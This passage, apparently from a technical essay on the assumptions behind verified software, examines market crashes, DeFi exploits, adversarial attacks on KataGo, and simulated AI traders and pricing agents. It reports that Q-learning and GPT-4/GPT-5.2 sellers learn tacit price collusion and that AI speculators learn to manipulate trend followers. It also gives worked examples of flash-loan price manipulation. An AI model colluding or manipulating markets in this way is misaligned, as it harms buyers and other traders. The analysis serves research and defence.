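| 1 (the first buyer keeps it) | settles at about 1,980 a minute | about 38 minutes |
| 5 | settles at about 3,270 a minute | about 24 minutes |
| 12 | keeps rising | under 8 minutes |

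The rate settles only if 0.09k is below 1, which means k must be below about 11. The model leaves out the price, and its numbers are invented. But it shows how a program can finish in 24 minutes a sale that its owner expected to take 38, even if no more people want to buy.

A minimum price, like the floor of 98 in the previous section, would have protected the firm without any assumption about volume, but it might have left the firm unhedged when it most wanted a hedge.

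### The dispute over the cause

In a statement issued the day after the final report, CME Group (2010) disputed the emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded on the day of the crash, and that the program sold more than half of them while the price was rising. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales.

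These figures are consistent with the regulators'. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold the other 40,000, or 53% of the total, during the recovery. A share of under 5% is also what we would expect if the program set its sales by the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, a program that sells 9% of the earlier minute's volume makes up only 4.5% of the later minute's.

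These figures are weaker as a defence, because they are shares of total volume, which includes the hot-potato trading. The program's 35,000 contracts equal as much as 44% of the 80,000 that long-term sellers sold net during the fall. CME Group also described the orders as designed to "dynamically adapt to market liquidity" by keeping to a target share of volume. That description presents the hidden assumption that volume tracks liquidity as a strength of the program, five months after the assumption had failed.

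*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined the high-frequency traders whom many people blamed, using records that show which account made each E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017 found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. They continued to buy small amounts, sell them quickly and keep their holdings small.

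This makes them reactive neighbours, at least over those four days. The program's assumption failed even though these traders behaved as before, because nobody had recently sold so much through them so quickly. Watching them trade for three days could have shown that together they would take only a few thousand contracts, but the firm's program could not have used that information because it measured only volume.

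Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019). Most buyers who might have wanted the futures at a low price were trading something else, such as a fund that holds the same 500 shares. Arbitrageurs normally connect these buyers with the futures sellers. Menkveld and Yueshen found that this arbitrage broke down shortly before the futures price hit its low, cutting sellers off from buyers who were still there.

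In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, another suspected contributor to the crash, who traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. According to the CFTC, on 6 May 2010 his program kept sell orders worth $170 million to $200 million just above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they almost never traded. These orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders.

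Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. His plea does not establish how much of the crash he caused, and he had switched the program off about five minutes before the low.

Daly thought the cause was simply a badly timed trade by someone who did not know the full depth of the market. That seems to understate the fault in the rule the trader chose, but most of these accounts are compatible. A large sale, a nervous market, thin inventories, broken arbitrage and fake orders can all contribute to the same fall, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them. An engineer checking the program would not have to choose between these explanations, because each describes how volume can stay high while willing buyers disappear, and the program had no defence against any of them.

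### Forced sales in October 2025

Prices can mislead a program as badly as volume can. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell steeply that evening. Within a day, exchanges had forcibly closed positions financed with borrowed money worth about $19 billion, according to the data firm CoinGlass, which was the largest total on record.

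The programs that close such positions are called liquidation engines. A borrower pledges collateral, and the engine sells it if its value falls too close to that of the debt. The engine is supposed to guarantee that the lender is repaid, but it can do so only if the price it reads is a fair measure of the collateral's value and buyers will pay close to that price when it sells.

Both failed for USDe, a token that its issuer, Ethena, designs to stay worth one dollar, on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while trading much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance was valuing its customers' collateral at the price in its own market.

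Suppose a customer pledged 1,000 USDe for an $800 loan, and the engine was set to sell the collateral if its value fell below $880. At a price of 85 cents the engine sells, although holders could still exchange the tokens for nearly $1,000 elsewhere. If few people are buying USDe on Binance at that moment, the sale lowers the price and puts the next customer's collateral below its threshold. The engine uses the market price to value the token, even though its own sales caused part of the fall.

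Binance paid about $283 million in compensation to customers who had used USDe and two similar tokens as collateral. It also said it would include the tokens' redemption value in its price calculations, which replaces the first assumption with a safer one. But Binance denied that the three tokens had caused the wider crash, saying the market reached its low at about 21:20 UTC and the tokens lost their value only after 21:36. If those times are right, the failure explains why some customers lost their collateral but doesn't explain the $19 billion. The evidence is weaker than for 2010 because much of it comes from companies with money at stake.

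### AI speculators that learn to plan

The high-frequency traders of 2010 followed their usual rules, as liquidation engines do, but Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have simulated markets in which some traders work out their own strategies. These traders use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error (Goldstein, 2026, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*). The program keeps a table with an estimated profit for every combination of situation and action, and after each trade it adjusts the relevant entry towards the result. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, less often as time goes on.

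In an earlier study, programs of this kind learned to trade less aggressively against one another and so earned more, a form of collusion. Goldstein calls that version of Q-learning "reactive" because it only responds to past results. The newer study uses "coupled" Q-learning, which has extra structure that helps the program anticipate how its actions will change later situations and plan accordingly.

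The model in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) has three groups of traders. A small number of speculators have information about the asset's true value. Positive-feedback investors, or trend followers, buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but constraints limit how much they can do.

The speculators can profit by misleading the trend followers. Suppose, for illustration, that good news raises the true value of a share from 100 to 105. The speculators all buy, and the price goes to 108. The trend followers see the price rising and buy as well, which takes it to 112. The speculators sell to them at around 112, and the price falls back to 105. The scheme also works in reverse, when the speculators push the price too low.

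Each speculator has a reason to sell before the others, because with the price at 112, whoever sells first gets the best price. A plan to hold on together is therefore least attractive when the bubble is largest, a problem economists call time inconsistency. The threat of punishment is also weak. Members of an ordinary cartel can deter cheating by competing hard afterwards, but in this scheme a speculator that cheats before a large bubble has formed has little to lose.

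Dou, Goldstein and Ji show mathematically that equilibria with such bubbles can exist despite both obstacles. Their simulated speculators then found strategies of this kind by themselves, although they could not communicate and had not been instructed to cooperate. They relied on price triggers, rules under which an unexpected price changes how a speculator trades. When trend following was strong, the speculators settled on creating bubbles and then unwinding them at the trend followers' expense, which made prices more volatile.

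Suppose one of the trend followers is a verified program. Its engineers have proved that its losses stay within a limit, assuming that price rises are usually followed by further rises, or at least not by sharp falls. Years of price data may support this assumption, but once planning speculators arrive, they have a reason to make it false, because the program buys after a rise. These speculators are strategic neighbours, although they only update a table and plan with it.

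The result comes only from theory and simulation. Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because the programs cannot detect whether they are in a laboratory. That answers one worry but not the bigger one, which is whether the simulated market resembles a real one. The scheme needs trend followers who keep following trends while losing money. Real ones may learn, run out of money, or change their rules after a second crash. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check real prices for the pattern.

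Other simulations suggest that much depends on the kind of AI. *Ex Machina* puts artificial investors in a fund that is harmed when many of them withdraw at once, so each has more reason to leave if others do. Q-learning investors too often withdrew too early, which made the fund more fragile. Investors based on large language models behaved more as economic theory predicts, but their differing beliefs made them worse at coordinating.

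In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), by contrast, traders based on language models showed the habits of human investors, whose writing the models had learned from, and produced market bubbles. The experimenters could change these habits by changing the prompt. An assumption about AI traders in general would therefore be hard to defend, and even an assumption about one model may stop being true when its owner changes the prompt.

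### What the Bank of England has seen

Regulators have become more worried over the past two years, mostly without new evidence from real markets. Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system as a whole. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) suggested that neural-network trading programs might learn to profit from amplifying shocks. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons, 2025) reported in October that Hall had told Parliament the Bank saw no such risk at present, though traders' programs might one day all move the same way.

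*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall went further in November 2026, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations show the first two. The third resembles what happened in 2010, when the traders involved used much simpler programs. No real market has yet provided a documented case of all three.

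The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks later on 26 November, notes that AI agents have become more sophisticated and that recent incidents show how hard they are to control, individually and in groups. But Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee considers the use of such agents in the most important financial functions limited so far. The committee is concerned that many agents reacting to similar information could move deposits and investments faster than banks and regulators can respond.

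In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of the financial firms that answered the full survey used AI agents to support decisions that people still made. Some 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover agents for every purpose, so they are a poor guide to how many agents trade. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), human traders said they did not expect to lose their jobs to agents soon, partly because of the risk that an agent would go rogue.

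The committee also warned that agents could destabilise markets even if each one did what its owner intended. The flash crash is an example with older technology. The selling program followed its 9% rule, the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and CME Group reported that its automatic controls had worked as designed. Checking each against its own specification would have found nothing wrong.

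The Bank of England is using simulations to find out more. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank's tests would look for herding. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, discussed the subject again in *Agents of change* (2026). In Project Logos, which the Bank runs with the Bank for International Settlements, AI agents manage portfolios in an artificial market.

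The feedback the Bank did observe in real markets in 2026 had a more familiar source, the many hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to follow similar strategies in government bonds. When some of them cut their positions, their selling helped push up interest rates on French government debt, according to the Bank's market contacts. The effect on British bonds was small.

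## Adversaries as neighbours: when the assumption becomes the target

The planning speculators in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations profited from the trend followers' losses. A neighbour that gains when a component's guarantee fails is an adversary, even if it bears no malice. This includes thieves, but also a trader who spots a badly priced loan or a game-playing program rewarded for winning.

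A correct proof that M ∩ A ⊆ G shows an adversary that the guarantee can fail only in runs where the assumption fails. The adversary therefore does better to list the assumptions and break the easiest one than to search a machine-checked proof for a faulty line. Having strengthened the other assumptions doesn't help the owner. The adversary's list includes assumptions that nobody wrote down, such as that the mathematical model matches the running code, or that the specification covers everything the owner wants to protect.

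### Rare events that someone pays for

Suppose a lender's engineers study three years of hourly prices for a small digital token, about 26,000 hours, and never see the price triple within an hour. If the hours are alike and independent, they can be 95% confident that the chance of it tripling is below about 0.01% per hour. Now suppose that tripling the price would cost a trader $4 million and earn $20 million at the lender's expense. The price will triple as soon as a trader with enough money notices. The engineers can't detect this risk in the old data, because the lender wasn't yet in the market and nobody had a reason to pay to triple the price.

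Backups have the same weakness. If two price feeds are each wrong for one hour in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both are wrong together for one hour in a million. But a trader who can move both will move them in the same hour. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues holds against an adversary only if ε bounds the chance of an error that someone is trying to cause, and a count of past accidents doesn't provide that bound.

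### Prices that a trader can move

The clearest cases come from decentralised finance, where blockchain programs called smart contracts lend and exchange digital tokens without a bank. Despite the name, they have no necessary connection with assume-guarantee contracts. They suit formal verification because they are short and deterministic, and often control a lot of money.

Many of them read prices from an automated market maker, a pool of two tokens that anyone can trade against. The most common design keeps the product of the two reserves constant, x × y = k, and uses their ratio as the price. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and 1,000 coins, so a token costs 1 coin. A lending program accepts the tokens as collateral and lends coins worth up to two thirds of the tokens' value.

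A trader pays 1,000 coins into the pool and receives 500 tokens, which leaves 500 tokens and 2,000 coins in the pool and keeps their product at 1,000,000. The ratio now gives a price of 4 coins per token. The trader pledges the 500 tokens, which the lending program values at 2,000 coins, then borrows 1,333 coins and never repays them, making a profit of 333 coins. Once other traders have brought the price back to 1, the lender holds collateral worth 500 coins against a debt of 1,333. The lending program has followed its specification at every step, but its engineers had assumed that they could sell the collateral at the pool's price.

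The trader doesn't need to own 1,000 coins and can instead borrow them with a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. If the repayment fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, so the lender runs almost no risk and a failed attack costs little more than the fee.

One of the best documented losses took place on 11 October 2022 at Mango Markets, an exchange built from such programs. The CFTC (2023) alleged that a trader built large positions whose value depended on Mango's own token, then bought the token rapidly on the three exchanges that supplied Mango's price feed. The reported price rose more than 13-fold in 30 minutes. The trader used the inflated positions as collateral to withdraw over $110 million, most of what other users had deposited, and later returned about $67 million. Taking prices from three exchanges is a sensible precaution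 against a fault at one of them, but it did not stop a buyer active on all three.

A jury convicted the trader of fraud and manipulation, but in May 2025 a judge vacated those convictions and acquitted the trader of a third charge. According to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025), the judge ruled that the evidence did not show false representations to Mango, a platform run by smart contracts. The threat of prosecution supported the assumption less than Mango's users may have hoped.

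### Putting the profit-seeker inside the model

Babel and colleagues (2021), in *Clockwork Finance*, drop the assumption that prices are fair and model the trader instead. They ask how much money a player could take out of the system by any sequence of actions that the rules allow. Blockchains process transactions in batches called blocks, and whoever assembles a block, traditionally called a miner, chooses which pending transactions go in and in what order. For a player P, a starting state s and a set 𝓑 of possible sequences of blocks, the extractable value is

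EV(P, 𝓑, s) = max over sequences in 𝓑 of (P's final balance − P's balance in s).

When 𝓑 contains every sequence that P could produce as a miner, this becomes miner-extractable value, or MEV. A miner can do anything an ordinary trader can and also controls the order of transactions, so the definition covers ordinary attackers too.

Security then becomes a limit on how much a new program adds to the total. A new program is ε-composable if

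MEV(P, s′) ≤ (1 + ε) × MEV(P, s),

where s′ is the state s with the new program installed. With ε = 0, the new program gives the player no additional way to make money.

Babel and colleagues illustrate a failure with a program that takes bets. A player stakes 100 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and collects 200 if a certain pool ever holds more ETH than tokens before a deadline. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 ETH and 1,050 tokens, and other people have submitted trades that would add 100 ETH in total and a similar number that would take it out again. If these are processed in a mixed order, they roughly cancel, and the pool may never hold more ETH than tokens. But a miner can win the bet by reordering these genuine trades. The miner places the bet, processes all the trades that add ETH, collects the winnings when the pool holds 1,100 ETH and about 955 tokens, and only then processes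 the rest.

The same betting program would be harmless in a quieter market. It takes about 25 ETH to move this pool's price far enough to win the bet, so if the pending trades and the miner's remaining money came to less than that, no ordering of the transactions would win. Whether two programs are safe together can therefore change from one block to the next. It can also change when a stranger installs a third program years later, so developers can't fully control their program's security.

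To apply the definitions, Babel and colleagues wrote formal models of four widely used systems, three exchanges and the lender MakerDAO, which together held $24 billion in March 2022. A verification tool either proves that the extractable value stays below a stated limit or returns a sequence of transactions that exceeds it. Nobody has to program the attacks in advance. The main results were:

- On a random sample of blocks from 2021, the order of other people's trades alone was worth about $56 million a month across the three exchanges. This is a lower bound, since the miner in this test could not add trades.
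- In one large arbitrage that a trader had carried out for a profit of 76 ETH, the tool found a way to make 123.
- If MakerDAO had taken its prices from an exchange pool, miners could have extracted $542,827 in the 20 worst blocks examined. MakerDAO did not do so, but more than 60 projects had proposed or adopted something similar.

The third result is the most useful to an engineer, because it puts a price on an assumption before anyone relies on it.

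The upper bounds hold only inside the model. In principle a miner may insert any transaction, but the tool considers only insertions that fit templates supplied by the user, and only programs that someone has modelled. It could search every possible order only for blocks with up to nine relevant trades, because the number of orders grows so fast. For larger blocks, it sampled orders at random. The definition also covers only one state at a time, because the best plan over a longer period depends on what everyone else will do.

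Extractable value is also limited because it counts only the player's gain on the blockchain. It does not account for an attacker who wants to do damage or has bet on the token's collapse elsewhere. In the lending example, the trader gained 333 coins while the lender lost 833. *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2026) addresses this with "local MEV", which measures the loss of a chosen set of victims. Its security condition requires that the programs already on the blockchain do not increase the value an adversary can extract from the new ones.

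### What attackers did to verified and audited code

Most verification still covers the code but not the economics. *Tridirectional Discriminating-Power Formal Verification of Smart Contract Reentrancy Defense* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof about a defence against reentrancy, an attack that calls a program again before the first call has finished. It explicitly excludes price manipulation, transaction ordering, attacks on voting and cascades of forced sales, all of which have caused large losses.

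Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Price is Only the Symptom*, collected 276 real economic attacks between October 2020 and March 2026, with total losses of $524 million. They trace these attacks to misplaced trust in values that an attacker can change, and argue that price is only one such value. In February 2026, for example, a token's own code removed tokens from its trading pool without removing the matching coins. An attacker triggered the removal repeatedly until the remaining tokens were very expensive, then sold, all without any price feed failing. Wu and colleagues also tested seven tools for detecting such weaknesses, and the best found 50.4% of the attacks. Many of the tools look for known patterns, which is a serious handicap because attackers can profit by inventing new ones.

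The loss at the exchange Balancer on 3 November 2025 involved formally verified code. Rekt News' *Balancer* puts the loss at $128 million and reports that in 2022 the firm Certora had proved key solvency properties, including that nobody could create new pool shares without depositing assets. The proofs didn't cover the direction in which the program rounded numbers. Certora (2025) traced the loss to a rounding error in the calculation of a central quantity and found that the newer version of Balancer rounded correctly.

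This was a bug, unlike the Mango case, where the code worked as intended. The proofs were sound, but users took "verified" to mean that their money was safe, which was more than Certora had proved. Years of normal operation are also poor evidence of safety. Balancer had handled billions of dollars since 2020, but rounding errors cost an ordinary trader next to nothing, while an attacker can choose the trades for which rounding matters most.

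Owners can stop reading prices from a pool and use an outside source that no trader can move, but they must then assume that the source is secure. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) reported that in July 2026 an attacker broke into the systems that delivered the trading platform's external price feeds. Kelp DAO relied on a single outside signer to confirm messages from other blockchains, and an attacker compromised it and took $292 million. The program that released the money "did exactly what it was designed to do", according to Runtime Verification, a firm that sells formal verification.

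Attackers seem to move on as owners repair the weakest points. Chowdhary (2026), in *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds*, reports that flash-loan attackers have shifted from manipulating prices to exploiting logic flaws in programs, and that these exploits now account for 55% of flash-loan losses. Better price feeds are one likely reason, though changes in which programs hold the most money could produce a similar shift. Either way, past attacks are a poor guide to where the next one will occur.

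An insurance payout can depend on whether a loss came from a faulty program or a false assumption. After attackers exploited prices on an exchange to take money from the lender bZx, an insurer that covered coding errors but not design flaws had to decide which had caused the loss. Babel and colleagues report that the insurer paid because the developers had intended to check for such price movements, and a coding error let the attack bypass the check. If the developers had never planned the check, their customers might have received nothing.

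### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Blockchain attackers have money to gain. A second well-studied case, from the board game Go, involves no money and no proof, only a program with a very strong record. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The program, KataGo, was the strongest freely available Go program of its time. It learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human.

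Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It could query a frozen copy of KataGo's neural network to predict its replies, but otherwise it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The first version won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means choosing moves directly from the network's output. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training this version took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

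Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and ran the attack again. The new adversary found a different weakness. It let KataGo form a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring, and captured it before KataGo reacted. It won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. An unpatched KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move.

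The adversary beat KataGo, a Go program that beats professionals, even though human amateurs could easily beat the adversary. KataGo's training had in effect assumed that opponents play roughly as KataGo does. Strong players do, so games against them would have revealed little. Idealised forms of self-play lead to a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent can gain by exploiting a weakness, but KataGo's actual training had not reached one.

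Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun to include ring-shaped positions in its training. Tseng and colleagues built a second defence by alternating attack and defence for nine rounds, so that KataGo learned from each new adversary in turn. For the third, they trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They then trained new adversaries against each one:

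| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions examined per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | 91%, with a new trick that involved no ring | 512 |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | 65% | 4,096 |
| More such positions, including from both attacks above (May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
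| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences had some success. Training against a known attack took few resources and worked well, and after nine rounds KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. The adversary that won 81% of games won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. Most of the successful attacks still used a ring, in variations no harder for a human to answer than the original.

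These figures describe Go programs from 2022 to 2024, and later training methods may do better, but the figures remain useful as evidence about testing. The final defended program had beaten every earlier adversary, but that record was little evidence of how it would do against the next one, which had trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suggested training on a much larger variety of attacks, or letting the defender keep learning while someone attacks it.

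### Proving the guarantee against every possible neighbour

The standard remedy is to allow the neighbour every possible strategy, as the seller with a minimum price did. In reactive synthesis, the algorithm takes a specification φ and looks for a strategy σ for the system such that

for every strategy τ of the environment, the run that σ and τ produce satisfies φ.

If such a σ exists, the specification is realizable. The definition treats the environment as an opponent that knows σ and wants only to make φ false, so the guarantee holds however the neighbours learn or plan, even if they act together. No amount of testing can provide this guarantee, and it may be the only acceptable standard for protecting a cryptographic key or a reactor.

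Such a guarantee still covers only the moves in the model. For example, Wang and colleagues' rule about passing ensured that the patched KataGo could not lose through an accidental pass, whatever the opponent did, but the next adversary won by capturing stones. New moves can also appear after the proof is complete. Babel and colleagues modelled a vote in which people stake tokens for or against a proposal. Using their tool, they found that a flash loan can swing the vote whenever x > z − y, where x is the amount available to borrow, z the stake against and y the stake in favour. If 600 tokens are staked against and 500 in favour, anyone who can briefly borrow more than 100 can pass the proposal. An engineer who had checked every possible voter before flash loans existed would have considered only the tokens voters owned.

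Adding more moves to the model makes the proof more relevant and the specification harder to meet. Often no system can meet it at all. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give a small example. The environment controls two signals, request and cancel, and the system controls one, grant:

- □(request → ○◇grant): after every request, a grant follows at some later step.
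- □((cancel ∨ grant) → ○¬grant): after a cancellation or a grant, there is no grant at the next step.

Both requirements are reasonable, but they conflict if the environment makes a request at the first step and sends cancel at every step after that. The second requirement then forbids a grant from step two onward, so the request is never granted and the first requirement fails. This one strategy makes the specification unrealizable, because no system can satisfy both requirements against it. An ordinary user has no reason to adopt the strategy, and most users would never notice the conflict.

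*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes two ways to repair such a specification: strengthening the assumptions or weakening the guarantees. Chatterjee and colleagues strengthen the assumptions. It is enough to assume that after each request the environment eventually goes at least one step without cancelling, unless a grant has already arrived. The system can then wait for a step without a cancellation and grant in the step after it.

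The other repair is to promise a grant on the condition that the cancellations stop. This needs no assumption, but it is useless to a customer whose rival never stops cancelling.

Tools can find the missing assumptions automatically. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes an algorithm that computes a strategy with which the environment defeats every possible system, then proposes assumptions that rule this strategy out. This is a good way to complete a specification when the neighbour is merely careless, but the added assumptions don't stop an adversary from using the strategy. Engineers can still use the computed strategy as a precise description of what they need to prevent by other means.

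Assumptions that rest on physical limits, like the width of the tank's pipe, hold even against an adversary. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) treats an assumption as a choice of which environment strategies to consider. In its typical example, the layout of a building means that a robot leaving Room 1 can only arrive in an adjoining room. No physical limit supports the assumption that a user will stop cancelling or that a token's price has not been manipulated. A lender that assumed nothing about prices could promise full repayment only by refusing every token as collateral.

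Much of this strictness is unnecessary when neighbours have goals that causing trouble would not serve. A person who wants to use the printer, for example, will not cancel their own request forever. Rational synthesis therefore requires success only against neighbours that pursue their own stated goals. Other models allow for a few malicious agents among many selfish ones.

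## Other AI systems as neighbours

Few of the AI systems that a verified component meets will be trying to break it. A firm builds a pricing program to earn a profit, and a patient uses a booking assistant to get an appointment. But these systems can still make the component's assumptions false in ways that people rarely do. They can adapt before engineers have time to measure them again, many of them can make the same mistake, and a developer can replace thousands of them overnight.

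| What AI neighbours can do | Assumption it threatens |
|---|---|
| Learn as fast as the component acts | Stationarity: the neighbour will respond tomorrow as it does today |
| Change overnight, when the owner installs a new version | Stationarity |
| Make the same mistakes, because they share training data or a base model (a general-purpose model that developers adapt into many products) | Independence: an error by one neighbour does not make an error by another more likely |
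| Exchange messages | Isolation: neighbours affect one another only through the channels in the model |

The best-studied failures involve sellers. Suppose a verified purchasing program must buy 1,000 units from two competing suppliers on a budget of $1,600. Its engineers have proved that it stays within budget, assuming the price never exceeds $1.60 per unit. They calculated that competition will keep the price near $1.47, so the assumption looks safe.

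### Sellers that punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers in which a unit costs 1 to make. The Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47 if the sellers meet only once, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92. Both sellers used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method of the planning speculators described earlier. In each period a seller chose one of 15 prices, remembering only the two prices of the period before. Its table therefore had 225 situations and 3,375 entries, and it updated one entry per period:

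Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the previous pair of prices, a is the price just charged, π is the profit it earned and s′ is the new pair of prices. The maximum is over the seller's next price a′. The learning rate α sets the weight of new experience, and δ, set to 0.95, is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. The last term lets a seller learn that a price cut can raise profit now but reduce it later.

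Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and a session ended once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. No general theorem says that such learners will settle, but nearly all of them did. Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π̄ is the average profit per firm, π_N the profit in the one-shot equilibrium and π_M the profit under monopoly. Competition gives 0 and monopoly gives 1. The sellers reached 0.85 in the main experiment, and between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings. The gain was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. When two sellers settled on the same constant price, the most common one was 1.78, at which the purchasing program would need $1,780.

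To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. If the price had been 1.78, the rival then cut its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both then raised their prices again, and in most cases the punishment ended within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money overall.

The two shops in the first section kept prices high by threatening to price low permanently. The Q-learning sellers never learned that rule. Calvano and colleagues think this is because learners experiment, so one of them would eventually undercut by accident and trap both at low prices. A temporary punishment is more robust because prices can recover after such an accident.

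### Collusion or faulty learning

Some simulated collusion may be an artefact of bad learning. In 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning firms restricted their output even when they had no memory of past actions and so could not punish anyone. Such firms have failed to learn that they could earn more by competing. A better program would learn this, and owners would soon switch to it.

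Calvano and colleagues checked for this by making collusion irrational. Without memory, their sellers earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When the sellers heavily discounted future profits (δ = 0.35), the profit gain fell from 0.85 to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of the remaining gain could come from the coarse grid of prices. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, both sellers ended up playing best responses to each other. On average, a seller gave up only 0.2% of its possible payoff. These results are good evidence that the sellers charged high prices because doing so was profitable.

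The objection is partly right about the Q-learning speculators mentioned earlier, which learned to trade less aggressively against one another. Dou, Goldstein and Ji write in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) that they colluded "without agreement, communication, or intent", and trace this to two mechanisms. When random trading is light and many investors pay little attention to information, the speculators learn price triggers, which work much like the sellers' punishments. In other conditions they collude because of "over-pruning", which means they discard a strategy too readily after poor results. Another version of the paper lists "both artificial intelligence and stupidity" as causes of the damage to markets.

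Either mechanism would push the purchasing program over its budget, but the cause affects how long the problem lasts. Better learning software should correct an error, but there is no reason to expect it to end a profitable punishment scheme. The cause also matters if an engineer replaces the assumption "the price is at most 1.60" with "the sellers play an equilibrium", because the new assumption covers sellers who punish price cuts but excludes those who have merely learned badly.

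### Language models and petrol stations

A second objection is that Q-learning is too slow for anyone to use. With typical settings, the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is about 19 months at one price a minute. Critics add that rivals could easily exploit such programs.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) responded in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* by testing language models, which are already trained, in the same market. A separate copy of GPT-4 set prices for each of two firms. Each copy received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself, and was instructed to maximise long-run profit. Nothing in the instructions suggested colluding, and the copies could communicate only through prices. They ran 21 sessions of 300 periods with each of two prompts. A session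 would last five hours at one price a minute.

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The first, which repeated that profit was the goal, brought the firms close to monopoly profit. With the second, which included the point that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales, the average price was about 1.69. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit corresponded to a Δ of 0.43, well below the Q-learning sellers' 0.85 but well above the competitive level.

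They also found evidence of a motive in the models' notes, where the models sometimes warned against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, they rewound sessions to an early period, replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the model choose again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. The evidence that the models punished price cuts is weaker than for Q-learning. When a competitor's price fell by 10 cents, a GPT-4 seller cut its own price in the next period by about 1 cent with the first prompt and about 0.2 cents with the second.

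Field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set prices. Because stations that choose the software may differ from the rest in other ways, the researchers used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it.

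In the 2020 working paper by Assad and the same co-authors, adopting the software raised profit margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had raised margins only by judging demand better, they should have risen at isolated stations too. In markets with exactly two stations, which give the clearest comparison, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. The data cannot show what the programs had learned, and adoption is inferred, so this is weaker evidence of punishment than a simulation provides, but much better evidence that the effect exists outside a laboratory.

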